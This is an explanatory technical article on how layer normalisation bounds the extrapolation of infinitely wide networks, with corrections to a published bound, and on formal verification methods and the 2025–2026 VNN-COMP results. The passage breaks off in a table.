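Ziomek and colleagues first consider fully connected networks without normalisation. They assume that the activation function acts on each number separately, has a derivative almost everywhere, and is positively homogeneous of some degree p above 0.5. Homogeneity of degree p means that multiplying the input by a positive number λ multiplies the output by λᵖ. ReLU and its leaky variants have degree 1. The kernel depends on the average of the activation's squared slope, and requiring p to be above 0.5 keeps that average finite. The authors also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of K, λmin, is positive, so that K has an inverse.

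Under these assumptions, their Theorem 3.1 shows that some finite training set makes the average prediction unbounded over all inputs. When one of the kernel's two inputs grows by a factor λ, the kernel grows in proportion to λ^(pᴸ) for large λ, where L is the number of layers. This growth is linear for ReLU at any depth, but for a squared ReLU in three layers it is proportional to λ⁸. The kernel is positive in the limit whenever the angle between the two inputs is less than 90 degrees. The proof uses training inputs that all lie within 90 degrees of one another and tracks the prediction outwards in the direction of one of them.

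A single training example already has this effect. The regression formula then reduces to

E[f(x)] = y′ · Θ(x, x′) / Θ(x′, x′)

Suppose an infinitely wide ReLU network is trained on a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 2, which is the small network's output there. If the biases (the constants added in each layer) are negligible, the average prediction at (t, 0) is 2t, so at (100, 0) it is 200.

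The theorem does not apply to every training set. If all the targets are zero, for instance, the average prediction is zero everywhere.

### How one normalisation layer bounds the kernel

Theorem 3.2 makes the same assumptions and also requires at least one layer normalisation with no gain, shift or small constant ε, anywhere in the network. Then there is a constant C such that Θ(x, x) ≤ C for every input x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the kernel between any two inputs lies between −C and C.

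The gradients of weights after the normalisation don't grow with the input, because the numbers reaching those weights no longer do. Weights before the normalisation still multiply large numbers when the input is large, but their gradients also pass back through the normalisation, which divides them by the standard deviation of the numbers entering it. That standard deviation grows at the same rate as the numbers, so the growth cancels.

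The calculation is simplest when the normalisation comes straight after the first linear layer. With d inputs and random biases of variance σ_b², the numbers leaving that layer have variance ‖x‖²/d + σ_b². The kernel then depends on its two inputs only through what the paper calls their soft-cosine similarity:

S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + σ_b²) / √((‖x‖²/d + σ_b²)(‖x′‖²/d + σ_b²))

For large inputs, this is close to the cosine of the angle between them. Since S(x, x) = 1 for every x, the kernel between an input and itself is the same constant for every input. If the biases are again negligible, a network of this design trained on the single example above predicts 2 at every (t, 0) with t > 0, whereas the ordinary network predicts 2t.

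The proof of this special case gets the derivative of the normalisation wrong by treating a rank-one matrix as a multiple of the identity. The conclusion still holds, because the correct derivative has the same factor of one over the standard deviation, and the rest of it depends only on the normalised numbers.

The theorem depends on infinite width. With many random weights, a larger input always spreads the first layer's numbers further apart, but with only a few units the numbers can coincide. In the two-unit network with layer normalisation from the previous section, both units receive the same number t at the input (t, 0). Their variance is zero however large t is, so the normalisation divides by √ε, which does not grow with t. The kernel at this input is t²/(2ε), which has no upper limit, although the network's output always stays between −1 and 1.

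An appendix extends the result in two ways. The first extension allows activation functions that are homogeneous only in the limit of large inputs, such as GELU and Swish, two smooth functions that approach ReLU. It excludes sigmoid and tanh because they approach degree 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The second extension covers sigmoid and tanh, along with convolutions, attention and any other operation in a mathematical framework called Tensor Programs, but it requires the network to begin with a linear layer followed immediately by layer normalisation. A transformer whose skip connections carry the original input past the first normalisation does not meet that condition.

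### The printed bound and a correct one

A bounded kernel gives a bounded average prediction, because k(x) is then a list of n bounded numbers and K⁻¹y does not depend on x. Theorem 3.3 puts a figure on it:

|E[f(x)]| ≤ n · √(C · max|y| / λmin)

This formula is wrong. With one training example, C = λmin = 1 and a target of 100, it gives a limit of 10, but the trained network outputs 100 at the training input. The formula's units are also wrong, because changing the targets from metres to millimetres multiplies every prediction by 1,000 but the limit by only about 32.

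A correct bound follows from splitting K⁻¹ into two square roots and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y| ≤ √(k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)) · √(yᵀ K⁻¹ y)

The first factor is at most √C. In the Gaussian process, Θ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x) is the variance that remains at x once the training data are known, and a variance cannot be negative. The second factor is at most ‖y‖/√λmin, and the length of y is at most √n · max|y|. Together these give the standard bound:

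|E[f(x)]| ≤ max|y| · √(nC / λmin)

The printed proof bounds the length of y by √(n · max|y|), which is too small when the targets are large. The bound on the length of k(x) has a similar error, and the proof uses 1/√λmin where the inverse of K can stretch a vector by 1/λmin. These errors don't affect the main claim that a finite bound exists.

| Training examples | Largest target | C | λmin | Printed formula | Standard bound |
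|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 316,228 | 316,228 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.2 million | 31.6 million |

The printed formula is lower than the standard bound only when the largest target exceeds the number of training examples. Otherwise it is a valid bound, though usually a much looser one. The formula appears in the theorem, proof and extended theorem of the preprint, which Ziomek and colleagues posted on 20 May 2025. The preprint's public record lists only that version, but the version in the conference proceedings may differ.

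Even the standard bound is loose. For 1,000 examples with C = 1 and λmin = 0.01, it allows predictions 316 times as large as the largest target. The bound is always at least √n times the largest target, because λmin cannot exceed C. For the 40,132 training examples in the paper's protein experiment, it is at least 200 times the largest target. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that they derived their bound for the worst possible dataset and that it may not be tight on average.

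The eigenvalue λmin is small when the kernel can hardly tell some training inputs apart. Suppose that two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other, so that λmin = 0.01, and that their targets are 1 and −1. To fit both, the regression has to multiply a tiny difference by 100:

E[f(x)] = 100 · (Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂))

At the two training inputs this gives 1 and −1, as it should. At another input the kernel values could differ by as much as 0.14, which would give a prediction of 14, equal to the standard bound.

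Layer normalisation right after the first layer can make λmin small, because the kernel then depends mostly on an input's direction and hardly at all on its size. In one dimension, with the paper's bias variance of 0.01, the inputs 10 and 20 have a soft-cosine similarity of 0.99999. Without biases the similarity would be exactly 1, so K would have no inverse and the theorem would not apply.

### Why the proof needs the training process

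Fitting the training data perfectly does not guarantee a bound of this kind. Proposition 3.4, which proves this, covers all weights that minimise the training loss, whether or not gradient descent would find them.

A network with one input z and one training example, with input 1 and target 1, shows how this happens. Let the first layer compute the four numbers M, z, −z and −M, where M is a bias. Their mean is 0 and their variance is (M² + z²)/2. After normalisation and ReLU, let the read-out ignore the two outer units and give the inner ones the weights w and −w, with w = √((M² + 1)/2). The output is then

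f(z) = z · √(M² + 1) / √(M² + z²)

For every M, this equals 1 at the training input, so the training loss is zero. As z grows, the output approaches √(M² + 1), which is about 1.4 for M = 1 and about 1,000 for M = 1,000. Each of these networks has a finite bound, as the formula for fixed weights implies, but no single bound covers all of them.

Ziomek and colleagues use the same idea for their general proof. They add two very large constants to a layer, which dominate its standard deviation, so the standard deviation barely depends on the input. The normalisation then divides by a nearly constant number, and the next layer multiplies by that number to undo the division. A network with layer normalisation can therefore approximate one without it over as wide a range of inputs as desired.

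Theorem 3.3 excludes these solutions because it assumes gradient descent from random weights of a standard size, which leads to one particular solution for each starting point. An engineer who has a finished network but no record of its training therefore cannot rely on the theorem and has to calculate a bound from the weights.

### From the average to one real network

The average of many networks can be small even when every one of them has a large output. If half of all training runs produced an output of 1,000 at some input and the other half produced −1,000, the average would be zero. In the infinite-width theory, an individual trained network is

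f(x) = E[f(x)] + f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f₀(X)

where f₀ is the network at its random starting weights and f₀(X) is the list of its outputs at the training inputs. The two extra terms cancel at every training input, but usually not elsewhere. At any other input they typically add up to a Gaussian random number, which has some chance of exceeding any limit chosen in advance. Training many networks and averaging their outputs would shrink this random part, but it would not remove it.

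Theorem C.3 in the appendix makes a stronger claim, that the same limit applies to the average *size* of the output, E[|f(x)|]. This cannot be right, because the limit is zero when every target is zero, but individual networks still give nonzero outputs away from the training inputs, so the average size there is above zero. The paper's proof covers only |E[f(x)]|, the size of the average output.

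Width is a further problem. The theory takes the width limit separately at each input, and for large inputs the argument in the appendix requires a network wide enough for that input. A real network has a fixed width, so the argument does not cover all inputs at once, and the inputs it is most likely to miss are the extreme ones that the theorem is about.

The theorem also assumes a squared-error loss, a very small learning rate and training until convergence. Most classifiers and language models use a different loss. The paper's experiments used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, and stopped after a set number of passes through the data.

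For one real network, the fixed-weight bound is the firmer guarantee, because it covers every input and involves no average. But it cannot replace the theorem at infinite width. If the normalisation comes just before the read-out, and the read-out weights are initialised randomly in the standard way, the bound is roughly the square root of the width, which is about 11 for 128 units and grows without limit as the width increases.

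### Experiments on finite networks

The theorem does not cover finite networks, so the evidence about them has to come from experiments. Ziomek and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on 100 points from a sine wave, a straight line or a quadratic curve. Some networks had no layer normalisation, and others had it before every hidden layer, before only the first or before only the last. They averaged each result over five random starts.

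Outside the training range, the ordinary networks extended the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. The networks with normalisation soon levelled off, and the position of the layer made little difference. As the theory predicts, the ordinary kernel at the starting weights kept growing with the size of the inputs between −25 and 25, while the kernels with normalisation levelled off.

These experiments confirm the difference in growth, but they don't show that levelling off is better. On the straight-line data, the ordinary network continued the correct trend, but the normalised networks did not.

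The next test used a real protein dataset of 45,730 examples, each with nine physical and chemical measurements. The networks had to predict a measure of structural similarity based on distances between atoms. Ziomek and colleagues trained the networks on 90 per cent of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on the remaining small proteins and all the larger ones. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The scores below are R² values averaged over ten random starts. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

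| Model | R² on small proteins | R² on large proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

All the models did about equally well on small proteins, but normalisation made a big difference on larger ones. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions on those, and its errors grew fastest with surface area.

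XGBoost's predictions are bounded for every input because it adds up the outputs of a finite number of decision trees, each of which can return only a finite number of values. Yet it did worst on the large proteins, so bounded output cannot be the whole reason that the normalised networks did better. What those networks predict within their bounds must matter too.

The last experiment tested age estimation from photographs of faces in UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 images of people aged 0 to 116, with five ethnicity labels. Ziomek and colleagues trained on the images labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested separately on those labelled "Others". A fixed image network extracted features from each photograph, and they trained only the layers after it, including two hidden layers of 128 units.

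Over 250 random starts, networks with normalisation before the first hidden layer reached an average R² of 0.47 on the unfamiliar group and 0.68 on the familiar ones. Networks with normalisation before every hidden layer scored 0.42 and 0.66. Normalisation before the second hidden layer alone did less well on the unfamiliar group, but still clearly better than none. The position of the normalisation layer mattered here, unlike in the other experiments. Two of the normalised designs used a learning rate three times that of the ordinary network, which could explain part of their advantage. The best design used the same rate as the ordinary network, so it is the fairest comparison.

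This experiment is also less closely related to the theorem than the other two. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and photographs of an unfamiliar group do not have larger pixel values than the training images. The improvement is useful, but it may have a different cause.

Normalisation can also help when numbers become too small. In *Layer Normalization Improves Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou studied transformers given longer sequences than they were trained on. They found that the variance of the attention layers' output falls as the sequence gets longer, even in frontier models. Attention computes weighted averages, which usually vary less when they cover more items. They report that layer normalisation helps correct this on two simple tasks, finding the largest item in a list and looking up an entry in a dictionary.

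### A bounded prediction can still be wrong

Ziomek and colleagues call their result "a certificate of safety for critical tasks", but they prove something weaker. Their theorem bounds an average over infinitely many networks, whereas a certificate concerns one particular network. The data and the kernel determine the bound, so it may not match the limit that an application requires. Suppose a robot arm's controller learned from examples of up to 12 volts. With the factor of 316 calculated above, the standard bound would allow an average output of about 3,800 volts.

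The paper's conclusion is more careful. It states that stable extrapolation need not be correct and that for some data a linear trend should continue, and it explicitly does not claim to have solved extrapolation. For example, the small network's true output at (100, 0) is 200. After training only on the small network's value at (1, 0), the ordinary infinite network predicts 200 at (100, 0), but the one with layer normalisation predicts 2, which is wrong by 198. Whether such an error is dangerous depends on the system that uses the output.

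### Other accounts of how networks extrapolate

Ordinary ReLU networks were already known to grow linearly outside their training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the output of a two-layer ReLU network, trained with squared error in the regime where the neural tangent kernel stays constant, quickly becomes linear along any line from the origin once that line leaves the training range. In their experiments, networks with other depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes behaved the same way.

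Part of this follows from the architecture alone, because a finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces and must eventually stay on one of them along any such line. The theorem adds that the network becomes linear along the line soon after the data end. These networks can therefore match a function far from the data only if the function is nearly linear in those directions. Theorem 3.1 extends the analysis to more layers and other activation functions, and shows that for some training sets the slope is not zero.

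Kang, Setlur and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). In their experiments, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the constant prediction that minimises the training loss. For squared error, this is the average of the training targets. If the training data were the small network's outputs at points spread evenly over the square, this average would be 2/3, whereas linear growth gives 200 at (100, 0).

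Ziomek and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. In very high dimensions, the kernel of an ordinary ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, and most inputs that differ from the training data may be that size. Most pairs of training inputs are also almost at right angles, so training sets like the one in the proof of Theorem 3.1 are rare.

The two results also involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. A photograph of an unfamiliar object can differ greatly from the training images while its pixel values stay in the same range, and Kang and colleagues' findings suggest that the network's prediction will then be near the average. If a sensor starts to produce readings far larger than any in the training data, linear growth in the network's output becomes a danger, and a normalisation layer or a clamp is more useful. The tendency towards a constant has been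 observed in experiments but not proved, so it cannot support a certificate for either kind of input.

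## Computing a certificate for a trained network

A verifier works on one trained network and one input region, so it can usually prove a tighter bound than a formula that covers every input. The main techniques are interval propagation, linear relaxation and splitting into cases. On the running example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, they give upper bounds of 4, 3 and 2. The true maximum is 2.

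### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. The inputs to the two ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4.

The bound is twice the true maximum because interval propagation bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. The first ReLU outputs 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but the method adds the two maxima as if they could occur together.

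This error grows with depth. In a network of ten linear layers that all use the running example's first weight matrix, with no ReLUs, every two layers double the input. The ten layers together multiply it by 32, so the outputs lie between −32 and 32. Interval propagation doubles the range at every layer and gives −1,024 to 1,024. However, the method takes little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network, and some training methods use it to make networks easier to verify.

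### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. Researchers call such a unit stable. An unstable unit has l below 0 and u above 0, and two straight lines enclose its output:

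αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the running example, both units range from −2 to 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two upper lines gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with plain ranges.

CROWN, a family of verification methods, applies this idea to networks of any depth by working backwards from the output (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). For an upper bound, the program replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then multiplies by the layer's weight matrix to express the bound in terms of the previous layer. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain, then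 sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the bound largest. On the ten linear layers above, this method gives exactly −32 to 32.

The lines depend on l and u, so the program needs a range for every hidden unit before it can bound the output. It usually gets these ranges by running the same backward procedure, treating each hidden unit as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

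The slope α can make a large difference to the bound. If the running example subtracted its second ReLU instead of adding it, the upper bound would be (z₁ + 2)/2 − αz₂. With α = 1, the largest value of this bound on the square is 3, but with α = 1/2 or less it is 2, which is the output's true maximum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early cannot make the result unsound.

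### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into cases can improve the bound of 3 on the original example. In each case, the program assumes that a particular ReLU's input is positive or negative, which makes that ReLU exactly linear. Better slopes cannot improve this bound, because it uses only upper lines.

Suppose the specification is f ≤ 2.5, which a bound of 3 cannot prove. The program first splits on the sign of z₁:

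- If z₁ < 0, the first ReLU outputs zero. The upper line for the second gives f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which is at most 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1).

Only the case z₁ ≥ 0 needs another split. Within it, f = 2x₁ if z₂ ≥ 0 and f = x₁ + x₂ if z₂ < 0, and both expressions are at most 2. So f is at most 2 in every case, and since f = 2 at (1, 1), no smaller upper bound is possible.

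This procedure is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a tree, with the original problem at the root and two branches for each split. The proof is complete when every path ends in a case that the program has proved. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so the procedure always reaches an answer if it has enough time, uses exact arithmetic and solves the final linear cases exactly.

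The conditions that define a case can also tighten its bounds. When both z₁ and z₂ are at least 0, f equals 2x₁. Over the whole square that expression can be as low as −2, although f is never negative. But subtracting non-negative multiples of z₁ and z₂ can only lower the value in this case, so

f ≥ 2x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂

for any β₁ and β₂ of at least 0. Setting both to 1 makes the right side exactly 0, which is the true minimum. The β-CROWN method searches for good values of these multipliers. Together with the slope search, it gives the verifier α,β-CROWN its name.

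A program can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the square into quarters lowers the bound from 3 to 2.5. Squares with sides of length h, where h is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, give a bound of 2 + h/2. This bound approaches 2 but never reaches it, whereas ReLU splitting reached it after two splits.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as many controllers. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The choice of which input to split also matters. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current bound and splits the input with the largest product. Here the bound is x₁ + 2, so x₁ has the largest product. Splitting x₁ leaves the bound above 2.5 on only one half of the square, while splitting x₂ leaves it above 2.5 on both halves.

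α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample. It starts from many points in the region and follows the gradient towards a violation, moving any point that leaves the region back inside. If this fails, it computes linear bounds once, and it starts branch and bound only if those bounds are too loose. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once. If the time limit expires before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

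### Exact solvers

Before these methods became common, researchers adapted general-purpose solvers to neural networks. In 2017, Katz and others published Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input z and output y, and at first leaves out the rule that connects them. The simplex algorithm might then return z = 1 and y = 1.5, which no ReLU can produce. Reluplex changes one of the two values to agree with the other and repairs the remaining equations. If the same ReLU keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits it into its two linear cases.

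Mixed-integer programming instead adds a variable δ to each unstable ReLU, which must equal 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, these conditions force y = z, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. A standard solver can then maximise the network's output. For the running example, the solver returns a maximum of 2 and an input that produces it.

Such solvers usually begin by letting δ take fractional values. With l = −2 and u = 2, the conditions then limit y to at most (z + 2)/2, which is the same upper line as before and gives the same bound of 3. The solver next fixes some δ at 0 or 1, which is the same as splitting on a ReLU's sign. Exact solvers therefore resemble branch and bound, but they solve a full optimisation problem for each case, which is hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, with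 α-CROWN computing the ranges for the hidden units.

| Method on the running example | Upper bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity bound from the centre (ordinary length) | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| Linear relaxation on four quarter squares | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Splitting on the signs of the hidden units | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | 0 |

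### Why verification is NP-complete

Shmuel and Katz (2026) recall in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. Verification here means deciding whether any input in the region breaks the specification. This problem is in NP because a "yes" is easy to check given the sign of every hidden unit at the offending input, which leaves only a linear problem to solve.

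To show that it is also as hard as anything in that class, one can turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. One output of the network can be 1 minus the sum of such terms, one for each clause, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

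The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. To exclude them, a second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

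The 2025 verification contest included 100 networks built on this principle, half from solvable puzzles and half from unsolvable ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units. The benchmark can also expose errors in verifiers, because its designer knew the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. A network with 300 unstable ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. But a good bound can settle a case after a few splits, so the combinations within that case don't have to be checked separately. For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues list search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases.

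The difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 passes z through unchanged and needs no split. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but it contains two unstable ReLUs. Another contest benchmark, ReluSplitter, uses this kind of rewriting to make networks harder to verify without changing their outputs.

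### Reducing the number of cases

Each split can double the work, so much recent research tries to settle cases earlier. One obstacle is what Shmuel and Katz call the convex relaxation barrier. For an unstable ReLU, the lines y = 0, y = z and the upper line form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can be tighter. At the input (1, 0) in the running example, the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5, for a total of 3, although the true total is 2.

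A bound that covers both units together avoids the problem. If y₁ and y₂ are the two ReLUs' outputs, then everywhere on the square

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1

This follows because the left side is convex, the right side is linear, and the two agree at all four corners. The right side equals x₁ + 1, so the bound is exactly 2 without splitting.

Finding such joint bounds for every group of units in a large network takes too long. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small set of units, chosen by the rules that verifiers already use to decide which ReLU to split. They added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. It solved 49 per cent more problems than ordinary Marabou and took 17 per cent less time. They compared it with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the results do not show an improvement over the fastest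 verifiers.

Clipping removes parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. In the running example, a proof that f ≤ 2.5 can start from the linear bound f ≤ x₁ + 2. Any counterexample must have x₁ + 2 > 2.5, so only inputs with x₁ > 0.5 remain. On that strip, both hidden units range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and the upper line for each becomes 0.8(z + 0.5). The new bound on f is 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4 and therefore proves the specification without splitting.

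*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added two versions of this idea to α,β-CROWN. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, as in the example, and then updates the range of every hidden unit. For a network with thousands of hidden units, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing all the bounds took 10 seconds. Complete clipping keeps the exact part of the box that satisfies the linear conditions. With one condition, the program finds the best bound by searching over a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

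On a graphics processor, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations. In the best instances, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96 per cent.

Ren and colleagues save time by skipping some of the bound computations in the tree. A verifier normally computes a new bound after every split, but the bound usually improves steadily along a path, so most early bounds are too loose to complete the proof. Their program makes several splits at once, then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems with digits and small photographs, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the network.

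### Layer normalisation, softmax and attention

A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but layer normalisation and softmax contain products, divisions, square roots and exponentials, which stay curved however often the program splits their ranges. Li and colleagues list all of these among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports. The program needs linear functions that enclose each one over the current range.

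For a product xy, with x between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, the standard upper bounds are

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓ·l_y and xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y

Two similar formulas bound the product from below, and together with the upper bounds they form the McCormick envelope. The error is largest at the middle of both ranges, where it equals a quarter of the product of their widths.

The normalised version of the running example shows how errors build up when a verifier relaxes a layer one operation at a time. This network computes x₂ · r, where r = 1/√(x₂² + ε) and ε = 0.00001. The variance x₂² lies between 0 and 1, so r lies between about 1 and 316. Since x₂ can be as large as 1, multiplying the ranges gives an upper bound of 316, although the true output is always below 1. The bound is so high because r is large only when x₂ is close to zero, and multiplying the ranges ignores this.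 Linear bounds on the square, the reciprocal root and the product account for part of this dependence, but even the best combination only lowers the bound to about 237.

Splitting the region tightens the bound where x₂ is away from zero. If x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1, both r and the bound are at most 2. For a range from −h to h, the bound is about 316h, so h must be about 0.003 for the bound to fall to 1. The fixed-weight formula gives a limit of 2 on the whole square without any search. A verifier that treats layer normalisation as a single operation can use that limit directly and pass much smaller ranges to later layers.

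Softmax has the same problem. With two logits between −1 and 1, each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives an upper bound of 3.69, though a probability can't exceed 1. The first probability also equals 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)), where each logit appears only once, so bounding this form gives the exact range of 0.12 to 0.88.

In attention, many of these operations follow one another. Each attention score is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. If the vectors have 64 entries and each entry has a range of width 0.2, the McCormick error in a single score can reach 0.64. After the exponential in the softmax, this becomes an error of a factor of 1.9. The layer then multiplies the resulting weights by vectors that also depend on the input, and it does this for every pair of tokens. Halving all the ranges reduces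 each product's error by a factor of four, but a long text has far too many ranges to halve one by one.

The transformers in the 2025 contest were therefore very small. Kaulen and colleagues describe two image classifiers, each with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. The specification allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its full range. The classifiers' designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training and needs no relaxation, so a proof on this benchmark covers attention and softmax but not layer normalisation.

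### The verification contests of 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest gives the best comparison of verifiers because the organisers run them all on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, and they give no extra points for speed within the time limit.

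In 2025 the contest had 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and nine extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. These are the results on the regular benchmarks, where the maximum score was 1,600.

| Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Refuted | Total decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
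| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 |

The ranking does not always follow the number of instances decided, because every benchmark counts equally. NNV decided fewer instances than nnenum but finished above it, having entered 15 benchmarks to nnenum's 11. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values, so its 1,122 "proved" results are not certificates. Its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

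Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second without tuning for individual benchmarks. It combines its bounds with a technique from logic solvers that uses each failed case to rule out similar ones. PyRAT and CORA mainly use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes that represent how several quantities depend on the same inputs.

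The totals don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a network used in practice. For some image benchmarks, the designers removed the instances that basic CROWN could already prove. For the transformers, they also removed instances where an attack had found a counterexample. Other benchmarks deliberately included many false specifications.

The 2026 contest took place in Lisbon, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. Its developers, Zhou and colleagues, say it also won every contest from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth.

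Vibecheck was new, and its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The program combines most of the techniques described above, including zonotopes, α-CROWN's slope search, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. It finished well ahead of nnenum, an older tool from the same university, which came eleventh. A high ranking shows that a tool answered many contest problems correctly, but it does not prove that the tool is sound.

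SuperSimple, a baseline entry, only searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools. Its developer intended it to show how much a non-expert can verify with modest computing power, and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

The organisers also introduced a new version of the contest's specification language. Unlike the old version, it can express rules that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. This makes it easier to specify, for example, that two networks must agree or that raising one input must never lower the output.

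### How large the networks and regions are

The difficulty of an instance depends on the size of the network and on how many inputs can vary and by how much. The 2025 benchmarks covered very different combinations of these factors.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
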